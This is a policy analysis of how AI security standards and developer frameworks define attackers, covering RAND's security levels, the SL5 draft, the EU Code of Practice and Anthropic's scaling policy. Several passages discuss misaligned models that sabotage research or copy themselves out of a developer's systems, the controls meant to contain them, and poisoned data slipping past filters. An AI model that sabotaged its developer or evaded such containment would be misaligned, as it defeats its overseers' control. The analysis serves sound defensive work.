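Firms A and B have some time before the Act's duties for high-risk AI apply. *AI Act*, a briefing by European Parliament Research updated in October 2026, gives the dates as amended that year by the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The duties were postponed partly because standards were missing, after CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission has not requested a standard for general-purpose models and points to a Code of Practice instead.

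The enquiry on prEN 18282, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, began on 7 May 2026. The Serbian standards body's record, ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 6 July as the end date, and DIN accepted comments in Germany until 15 July. The result doesn't appear to be public. A June catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, lists 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. That would leave providers of recruitment software less than 11 months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

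prEN 18282 does not currently give a presumption of conformity. The first standard to give one under the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That month, the European Parliament's researchers listed all the other standards as still under development.

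The first edition may keep the wording of May 2026 even if commenters objected to the "small perturbation" definition or to vague acceptance criteria. A draft normally goes to a second, formal vote after the enquiry, but in October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive, they can skip the formal vote, publish the standard and deal with comments in the next version.

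The Commission would still have to decide whether to cite the standard. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has asked whether the Commission would replace deficient standards with "common specifications" of its own. The inquiry also concerns secrecy. The Commission told the complainant that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing the drafting committee's minutes with the public, so outsiders have no official record of why the drafters chose a particular attacker. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

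## RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft: protecting model weights from named adversaries

The public part of prEN 18282 doesn't specify how capable an attacker providers should assume. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, is far more specific about one asset, the weights of the most advanced AI models. It defines five classes of attacker by headcount, time and money. A task force has since drafted a standard for defending against the strongest class.

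### Why steal a model's weights

Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and research. Estimates in 2024 put the training cost at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids these costs. They need only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. They can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The developer can't undo the theft, and at least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked permanently.

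Weights are also easier to guard than the rest of an AI system, because they take up terabytes and few people need to read the whole file. An engineer can memorize an architecture, by contrast, and much training data comes from public sources. RAND therefore limited its scheme to the theft of weights and left out sabotage, data poisoning and misuse of the public interface.

### Five attackers and five security levels

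Nevo and colleagues call their classes of attacker operational capacity categories. The figures are approximate upper limits.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Existing advantages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
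| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

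These figures settle cases that IEC 62443 leaves open. For example, the four criminals with three months and €100,000 exceed the limits of OC2 but fall well within those of OC3.

The gaps between categories are wide, though. A $50 million operation exceeds OC4, so a system built to stop OC4 might not stop it. The budgets also cover only the operation itself. A government can reuse a secret software flaw it has already found at little extra cost, so at the top of the scale, existing advantages may matter more than the budget.

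OC3 also includes insiders, such as a senior researcher who has little money but can access sensitive systems. Nevo and colleagues group insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, but that doesn't make the two attackers alike. A single scale of capacity fits insiders badly, and the IEC scale likewise had no natural place for Vitek Boden.

RAND defines each of its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category of attacker it should stop. These levels are unrelated to the four in IEC 62443.

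| RAND level | Attacker | Strength of the claim | Example of a measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | "can likely thwart" | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | OC2 | "can likely thwart most" | Weights stored only on servers |
| SL3 | OC3 | "can likely thwart" | Insider threat programme |
| SL4 | OC4 | "can likely thwart most" | Hardware limit on the rate of output |
| SL5 | OC5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" | Completely isolated network for storing weights |

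### How RAND arrived at its figures

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies. They developed the five categories in consultation with experts, but they give no calculation that leads to 1,000 people or $1 billion. The figures are round numbers that mark points on a continuous scale. Their method for assigning security measures to levels was more systematic:

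1. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password cracking, bribery and armed break-ins, and looked for real cases of each.
2. Experts rated how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They generally assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 security.
3. A defence against a method went into the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. If a method scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, the defence against it entered at SL4.
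4. They revised the lists with the experts, partly to add backup layers in case one defence failed. SL3 requires two independent layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals could therefore overlook them.

The scores are rough because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the published numbers represent a "center of mass" of their opinions rather than an exact average. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. RAND had little public evidence to settle this, because most operations by the best-resourced states stay secret.

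The scores also date from 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with few resources more dangerous. If AI agents let one hacker do the work of ten, that hacker would still be OC2 by headcount but could be as capable as OC3.

### The SL5 draft and its attacker

Nevo and colleagues wrote that their levels were "not meant to be used as a standard", but the SL5 Task Force is turning the highest level into one. The task force, whose members include security engineers from leading AI companies, has published a first draft, version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, so that companies have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, says on its web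 page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that present best practice falls short of SL5.

The draft's attacker has OC5 resources, equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. RAND's attacker only wants to copy the weights, but the draft also covers attackers who want to corrupt or disable a model, or steal the research and software behind it. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and that a rival state would have strong reasons to steal from or sabotage.

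Like NIST's overlays, the SL5 draft adapts SP 800-53, but it describes the attacker first, so readers can trace individual controls back to that description.

#### The air gap

An attacker whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge probably has ways into software that nobody else knows about. RAND concluded that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The draft therefore prohibits any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks, which is known as an air gap. The weights sit in "weight enclaves", more tightly controlled areas within that network. Encrypted lines may link separate sites, but each line needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

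A model behind an air gap can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues accept this limitation because they expect the most advanced models to be increasingly valuable for a company's internal research. However, RAND's list of attack methods includes getting into air-gapped networks, and the draft has further controls for an attacker who gets in.

#### The limit on outbound data

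One of these controls is a hardware-enforced limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, set low enough that copying the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed the theft. If the model takes up *S* bytes and the attacker can stay hidden for *T* seconds, the rate has to be below *S*/*T*. For a 2-terabyte model and an attacker who stays hidden for five years, that is about 12,700 bytes per second. At a million bytes per second, the theft would take only 23 days.

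This requirement comes closest to the precision of cryptography, because a simple calculation connects it to the attacker. Of the attacker's resources, only time affects the result, since a thousand experts can't send data through the limiter any faster than ten can unless they tamper with it. But the draft gives the attacker's time only as "years" and leaves each company to set the limit. It also doesn't fill in the underlying NIST control's blank for how often to test whether data can be smuggled out.

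A strict limit also restricts legitimate work. At about four bytes per token, 12,700 bytes per second allows roughly 3,200 tokens per second, shared by everyone outside the enclave. To reduce the data leaving the enclave, the draft suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and doing data-heavy work inside. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would work with little disruption, while others considered them ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. A thief could also compress the weights, and a copy a quarter of the size would take a quarter of the time to steal.

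The limit doesn't protect small secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies RAND's five attacker categories to the research methods that make models better, which someone can reveal in a short conversation. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit some routes to these methods, such as former employees and badly configured systems. An attacker who can't steal a company's weights may therefore still be able to learn how the company trained them.

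#### Staff vetting

An air gap does little against an employee whom a state has bribed, blackmailed or planted, so the draft also sets rules for staff. It grades jobs from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for the people who look after the weights. These grades don't correspond to the security levels SL1 to SL5. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances. Staff must report foreign contacts at SenL-3 and above and travel at SenL-4 and above, and those at SenL-5 accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5.

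Only SenL-5 staff may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 people have SenL-5 status and the attacker has a 1% chance of recruiting each one. The attacker would have a 26% chance of recruiting at least one, but only a 3.6% chance of recruiting two or more. The two-person rule helps less if the first recruit can get an accomplice hired.

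### How the building depends on the attacker's goal

For its buildings, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle highly classified information. A company applies one selection of these rules if it is mainly worried about the theft of weights and encryption keys. It applies another if it also fears sabotage, the theft of research methods, or a model that acts against its developer. The draft doesn't list the two selections, but the purposes of individual measures suggest how they might differ:

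| What the company fears | Measures that become more important |
|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Double-door entrances, and a ban on wireless devices |
| Theft of encryption keys | Shielding against electromagnetic leaks, since a key may be only 32 bytes long |
| Theft of research methods | Soundproof walls and no windows |
| Sabotage | Separate power, cooling and fire suppression |
| A model that sends out secret signals | Shielded racks inside the shielded building |

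Soundproofing matters mostly for protecting research methods, since an attacker can't steal terabytes of data by listening through a wall. The power supply and cooling matter more if the attacker wants to stop the work. The draft lists the separation of these services between secure areas as an open question.

It is sensible to let the attacker's goal determine what a company builds, but then a government or customer can't tell from "SL5" alone what the company has protected against. One company could build defenses against theft only and another against both theft and sabotage, and both might claim SL5. Each would have to state the attacker's goal along with the level.

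### The gaps the draft admits

Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private version of government clearance, but doubt that it is enough. A company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign service, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, similarly argue that the federal government should treat the security of leading AI companies as its own responsibility. SL5 calls for private companies to defend against foreign governments, which US nuclear operators don't have to do.

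A second gap concerns data that enters the network. Training data, code and documents may contain text or images designed to corrupt a model, so the draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it. But according to the draft, the best available defences "are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". The detailed controls make this worse by requiring human review only for data that the automatic detector flags or can't process, and by allowing reviewers to check just a sample of that data. An attack that evades the detector can therefore enter without anyone looking at it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past most of the filters they tested, and an OC5 attacker would have far more resources.

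The draft also treats misaligned AI models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as an insider threat. It includes no measures specific to them, on the grounds that defences against states largely overlap with those needed against such models. This reasoning holds up fairly well for a model that tries to escape, because the air gap and the limit on outbound data apply regardless of who sends the data, but it is less convincing for sabotage. The draft assumes that models will write and run research experiments, so a misaligned model would already have authorised access, and a background check can't reveal its intentions. RAND's categories don't describe such an attacker either, since it has no team or budget.

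### How could anyone verify SL5?

A company can use RAND's lower attacker categories as test specifications. To check its resistance to OC3, it can hire ten experienced professionals for several months and give some of them an employee's access. RAND's SL3 measures already include tests by an elite outside team with access to the design and code. A company can't fully test its resistance to OC4, even if it can afford the $10 million budget, because private testers can't lawfully blackmail an employee or tap a telephone network.

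Outsiders already use the scale to judge companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a December 2026 *Financial Times* report in which two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below SL3. Such a rating is hard to interpret without the reviewers' method, because it could mean that testers with OC3's resources barely got in, or only that a company had most of the SL3 measures in place.

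For SL5, Nevo proposes quarterly test attacks by the US National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA, using techniques that commercial testers can't replicate. These would be the most realistic tests available, but still small. An exercise with 50 people for three months amounts to 12.5 person-years, whereas an attack by 1,000 people over three years amounts to 3,000. A successful test attack would show that the system wasn't at SL5, but a failed one would be little evidence that the system could withstand an attacker with 240 times the effort. A lack of known thefts is also weak evidence, because the most capable intruders usually go undetected for years.

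Assessors can check individual controls more reliably. They can measure the rate at which data leaves an enclave, inspect the walls and confirm that two suppliers made the encryption devices. Mathematical proofs can show that some critical components follow their specifications, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that combines such proofs with links that carry data in only one direction. These proofs don't show that the system would withstand a bribed employee.

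Even these checks need an independent assessor. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides little, since the company is essentially approving itself. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and identified verifying compliance as one of four essential elements of an enforcement system.

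The wording of SL5 reflects these limits. RAND wrote that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. The draft shortens this to "could plausibly thwart" and drops "most", which makes the claim slightly stronger without new evidence. Both versions rest on expert argument, which assessors could still examine by checking whether the defences counter every known attack method feasible for OC5. Version 0.1 would fail this check because, by its own account, it has no adequate defence against malicious data from outside.

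## The EU Code of Practice and developers' frameworks: attackers chosen by the developer

The SL5 draft specifies the same attacker for every company that wants to reach that level. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, each developer chooses the attackers it will defend against and reports its choice to a regulator. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025. It covers models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

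The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with attackers. It applies to the most advanced models, which the AI Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission says companies can rely on the chapter to comply with their obligations under the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that these include ensuring the cyber and physical security of their models.

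### What a Security Goal has to contain

A company that signs the Code must define a Security Goal, a statement of the threat actors that its security measures should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

The Code covers foreign intelligence services only under the phrase "other expected threat actors". A company could leave them out by claiming not to expect them, though a leading developer would have trouble defending that claim. The Code also doesn't require developers to state how many people the attackers have, how long they can work or how much they can spend. "Criminal hackers" would be an acceptable description, even though it could mean either RAND's OC2 or its far better-funded OC3.

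The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but less sense for sabotage, because someone who tampers with an exempt model can still harm the people who use it.

To meet its goal, the company has to apply a list of measures:

| Purpose | Examples from the Code's list |
|---|---|
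| General security | Multi-factor authentication, phishing filters, regular software updates |
| Protecting unreleased weights | A register of every copy, encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Limiting access to the weights | Checks of who has access at least every six months, limits on the rate of output |
| Insiders | Background checks, sandboxes that stop a model from copying itself out, checks for tampered training data |
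| Assurance | Security reviews, red-teaming, bug bounties, integrity tests of staff |

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the regulator. It may also phase the measures in as its models become more capable. Few of the measures include figures. For example, the Code mentions limits on the rate of output but doesn't set a rate, and a goal that only names a type of attacker doesn't include the time limit needed to calculate a rate.

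The Code is more exact about testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or launch a cyberattack than about testing the company's own security. Those who test the model must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people who might misuse it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most of these tests, lists suitable qualifications, and normally requires independent evaluators as well. For attempts to break into the company, it asks for "frequent" red-teaming "as appropriate", and it expects independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. The Code could have applied the same rule to security by requiring red teams as capable as the attackers in the Security Goal.

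Before releasing a model, the company must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report sets out the Security Goal, the measures, and how the measures meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's report on model weights as an example of such guidance, so the AI Office has an outside benchmark that the public part of prEN 18282 lacks. However, CSET notes that companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

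### The attackers in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic had published a list of attackers before the Code existed, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, from May 2025, includes the ASL-3 Security Standard, for models that could, for instance, significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or chemical weapons. The company had to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal such a model's weights.

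| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 in version 2.2? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorists | Yes |
| Corporate spies | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new attack methods | No |
| Employees who can't get access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
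| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
| Employees working for a state or under its pressure | No |

This is more than a Security Goal requires, because it also names the attackers the measures need not stop. Like IEC 62443 and the Code, it gives no budgets or time limits for attackers, so two testers could still disagree about how skilled the corporate spies should be.

Anthropic left out the strongest outsiders because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that helps beginners. This is a better reason than cost, and tests of the model's abilities can check it. But it holds only if a state that steals the weights keeps them to itself. A leaked copy would be as useful to the terrorists whom ASL-3 is supposed to stop as one they had stolen themselves.

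### The insider exclusion of May 2025

The exclusion of employees with access was new in version 2.2. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes the change on its page of updates as a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days after the change, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for the release of Claude Opus 4.

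In this footnote, "sophisticated" describes anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A new engineer with a routine permission is therefore a sophisticated insider, while an expert hacker in the accounts department is a basic one. The policy doesn't give the number of employees in each group or specify which systems "process" the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the exclusion applies to a handful of engineers or to most of the research staff.

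Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first, about weapons, was that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. Anthropic also argued that employees hardly affected the risk because relatively few of them could steal the weights. The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, but the number of possible thieves is a poor measure of the danger, because one employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards.

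The second reason concerned models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic held that the main risk from these models was sabotage by the model itself, which generally doesn't depend on stolen weights. This reasoning leaves out a rival that steals such a model to speed up its own research and takes fewer precautions.

The exclusion also makes the rest of the list harder to test. The standard covers criminal groups, which often steal employees' passwords. Suppose a red team playing such a group takes over the account of an engineer with access to the weights and copies them. Anthropic could count this as a failure, because the attackers were criminals, or put it outside the standard, because they had the access of a sophisticated insider.

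Given the timing, Anthropic may have been correcting the scope of a standard that was about to apply, or it may have lowered the standard to a level it could meet. The published documents don't show which. To rule out the second explanation, a company could have an outside assessor record, before any change, whether the company met the old wording.

The Code might not have prevented the change. A Security Goal copied from version 2.2 would include "insider threats", because it covers employees without access to the weights. But the Code's list requires background checks on staff who can read or alter unreleased weights, and the footnote excludes those staff. The AI Office could reasonably reject such a goal as too narrow, though a company could reply that it had met the literal wording.

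### What became of the standard in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, includes a promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but its main text doesn't repeat the list of attackers. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The strongest attackers are mostly in the recommendations:

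| What the model can do | Attackers in the industry recommendation | Recommended security against theft |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced teams | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Teams backed by leading states; insiders with the most access | Roughly RAND's SL4 |

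Version 2.2 had stricter written requirements. For models that could dramatically accelerate AI development, it required at least a standard that would protect against theft by "state-level adversaries". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required measures in place before a model reached the next level. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards.

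Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be right about competition, but it doesn't make a state less likely to steal the weights. Anthropic does at least use separate columns for what it thinks the danger calls for and what it will commit to by itself. The NRC failed to separate these judgements when it revised its design basis threat.

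The recommendation for automated research is also lower than one would expect from RAND's scale, because a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic adds that the requirements should match the strongest plausible attackers, except those that follow the same safety rules. Anthropic itself plans research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but does not promise to reach a particular level.

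A developer can also change the point at which its framework calls for protection against a stronger attacker. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold in the second row of the table. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" those trying to make such weapons, but now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to the same article, Anthropic accepts in its risk report that its models may significantly help relevant attackers, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the SL4 recommendation might already have applied. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording tracks the threat more closely.

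### How other developers describe the attacker

A company can specify its attacker in one line by citing RAND's SL3, which gives a tester figures for the attacker's staff, time and budget. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, does this. It was published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The template requires its hypothetical developer to reach SL3 before it develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself or help non-experts make weapons that could kill more than 100 people. For models that speed up AI research, it asks for SL3 "or higher" and protection against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. METR warns that these measures may not be sufficient.

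Developers' own documents vary more. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 matched dangerous abilities to RAND's levels, from SL2 for help with weapons to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The company recommended these levels for the field as well as for itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead listed kinds of security control, such as access management, supply-chain security and independent audits. xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter of the Code, said in August 2025 that it aimed to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor".

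| Document | How it describes the attacker |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Names attackers it covers and excludes |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Names attackers and RAND's SL4 in its industry recommendations |
| METR's template (August 2025) | Cites RAND's SL3 |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Cites RAND's SL2 to SL4 |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Lists controls |
| xAI (August 2025) | Names one broad type of attacker |

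RAND's levels are the easiest to compare across companies, though a company that cites one still has to state separately whether it defends against sabotage. xAI's phrase is clear about states, but it doesn't specify whether the attacker is a single hacker or a large criminal group, or whether an employee counts. OpenAI's list is the hardest to dispute because critics have to work out which attacker the controls assume before they can object to that choice.

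### Two American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer uses cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". This covers theft and sabotage by insiders and outsiders, but the developer doesn't have to name the attackers or state how capable they are. The law has stronger publicity requirements than the Code. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

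Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and its suppliers, covering risks such as insiders, data poisoning, tampering and theft. Like ETSI's baseline standard, the section identifies kinds of threat but does not specify how capable the attacker is. The department decides that, and it has less reason than a supplier to assume a weak attacker, because it is the customer and has its own intelligence on foreign attackers.

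### Should the developer choose?

The best argument for letting developers choose the attackers is that they know their models, and a clear choice exposes them to criticism. Anyone could compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's footnote and see which employees were no longer counted among the attackers covered. By contrast, the NRC's commissioners removed two weapons from the design basis threat in a document the public still can't read. If Anthropic had promised only "adequate protection" against insiders, it could have made the same change without revising the text.

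However, the developer has the same conflict of interest as a provider under prEN 18282, and strict defences also slow its research. CSET notes that the Code as a whole lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. It expects that requiring companies to set their criteria in advance will stop them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. In May 2025, Anthropic changed its written standard eight days before the standard took effect, which suggests that this protection is weak. The Code also allows such revisions, although the company must log how and why it changed its framework.

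A regulator could correct for this by rejecting goals that are too weak. With 5 to 15 companies to oversee, the AI Office can read each report closely, which no authority could do for every high-risk system under the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reported that the AI Office could enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. There appears to be no public decision on whether a company's Security Goal was strong enough or whether the company met it.

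Independent researchers mostly have only the companies' documents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues matched quotations from such documents to the Code's measures. This can show that a company has described a measure, but not that the measure would stop an attacker.

Anthropic's own checks don't fill the gap. Its policy provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but explicitly excludes results from that review. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers need experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, but they don't need experience in breaking into companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic's policy, can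 also demand a review, but according to The Next Web it had not done so.

Unnamed sources gave the closest thing to a public verdict when they told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's SL3. Even if they are right, their rating doesn't show whether Anthropic met the standard it set itself in version 2.2. RAND's OC3 includes a senior researcher with access to sensitive systems, whereas the attackers covered by Anthropic's standard did not include employees who could get access to the weights. Anthropic could therefore have met its own standard and still fallen short of SL3.

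## How the cases compare, and how to write an attacker clause

Anthropic wrote its own list of attackers, the NRC writes one for every US nuclear plant, and smart card makers pick from levels that other people defined. The schemes also differ in whether anyone can test the result and in what happens when attackers improve.

| Scheme | Who chooses the attacker | Units | Evidence for the choice | Test of resistance | How the choice changes |
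|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's post-quantum call | NIST | Queries, logic gates | Years of attacks on AES and SHA | Researchers try to break the scheme | Strength moves with the reference ciphers |
| Common Criteria for smart cards | Developer picks a level; expert groups set the points | Points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment | Laboratories' experience | Laboratory attacks the product | Expert groups revise points and catalogue |
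| US nuclear plants | NRC | Attackers, weapons and explosives (numbers secret) | Intelligence and past attacks | Mock attacks | Commissioners vote |
| IEC 62443 | Plant's owner | Four levels described in words | Owner's risk assessment | Certifiers check a list of controls | Owner resets the target |
| FIDO biometrics | FIDO Alliance | Time, skill and equipment for each fake | Known fakes | 150 attempts with each kind of fake | FIDO moves fakes between levels |
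| Image-classifier research | Researcher | Size of change, *ε* | Mostly convention | White-box attack | No set procedure |
| EN 304 223 and NIST's overlays | The firm | None required | Firm's threat analysis | Mostly the firm's own tests | No set procedure |
| prEN 18282 (public part) | Apparently the provider | None given | Provider's risk assessment | Adversarial tests | Not public |
| RAND's levels and the SL5 draft | RAND and the task force | People, time, money | 32 expert interviews, known attacks | No full test of the top level | New drafts |
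| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Types of attacker | Developer's risk assessment | "Frequent" red-teaming | Developer revises and logs its reasons |

Under IEC 62443, EN 304 223, the Code of Practice and apparently prEN 18282, the organisation that chooses which attacker to defend against also pays for the defences. Smart card makers have the same conflict of interest, but they choose from a public scale. A maker that assumes a weak attacker gets a certificate for a low AVA_VAN level, so a bank can refuse to buy the card. Under EN 304 223, a firm that assumes a weak attacker makes the same declaration of conformity as one that assumes a strong attacker.

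A company can commission a test that matches a standard's attacker model only if the standard describes the attacker in measurable units. It can copy RAND's figures into a contract with a testing firm, but the firm would have to guess what "moderate resources" or "criminal hackers" meant.

The evidence for most of these choices, including the NRC's and RAND's, is thin. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the existing frameworks for analysing adversaries well developed but "restrictively retrospective". Drafters of an AI standard will also have to reason from past attackers, so a good procedure for revising the attacker model matters more than getting the first version exactly right. Smart card experts have the best procedure in the table, because they can revise their points without waiting for a new edition of the Common Criteria.

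### Should a standard fix the attacker?

If a standard specifies the attacker model, every product is tested against the same attacker. Buyers can compare products, laboratories can prepare one procedure, and providers cannot make the test easier for themselves. *AI Security Priorities* argues that vague guidance lets organisations give testers too few resources, "impose unrealistic constraints, and claim compliance while remaining vulnerable".

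Defenders of individual justification reply that no committee can foresee every use, from advice on farm pests to police face recognition. They can add that a fixed attacker specification becomes a target to meet. At one nuclear plant, guards left their posts once they had accounted for the specified number of attackers. *AI Security Priorities* warns of the same pattern in audits, where organisations work on what the auditor measures and neglect the underlying security. It also expects some organisations to reject requirements that are too rigid.

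Much of this disagreement comes from specifying all of the attacker's attributes together. The attacker's goal and access depend on the product, and the provider usually knows them best. Skill, working time and tools depend largely on what attackers can hire, buy or download, which is much the same for everyone. A job applicant and a bank-transfer fraudster attack different systems, but both can rent the same AI model at the same price. A security agency can track those prices better than most providers. A standard could therefore set the skill, time and tools itself and have the provider describe the goal and access. A few assets, such as the weights of the most advanced models, need a separate grade because they attract states with resources that nobody can buy.

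Individual justification also depends on having someone competent to read it, which is realistic for the few companies under the Code of Practice but not for every provider of high-risk AI. Who should choose the attacker also depends on who bears the loss. A bakery owner who underestimates attackers mostly loses the bakery's own production, so owners can reasonably choose for themselves. A recruitment provider who makes the same mistake harms job applicants, so the standard should set at least a minimum.

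### Fixed grades with a choice between them

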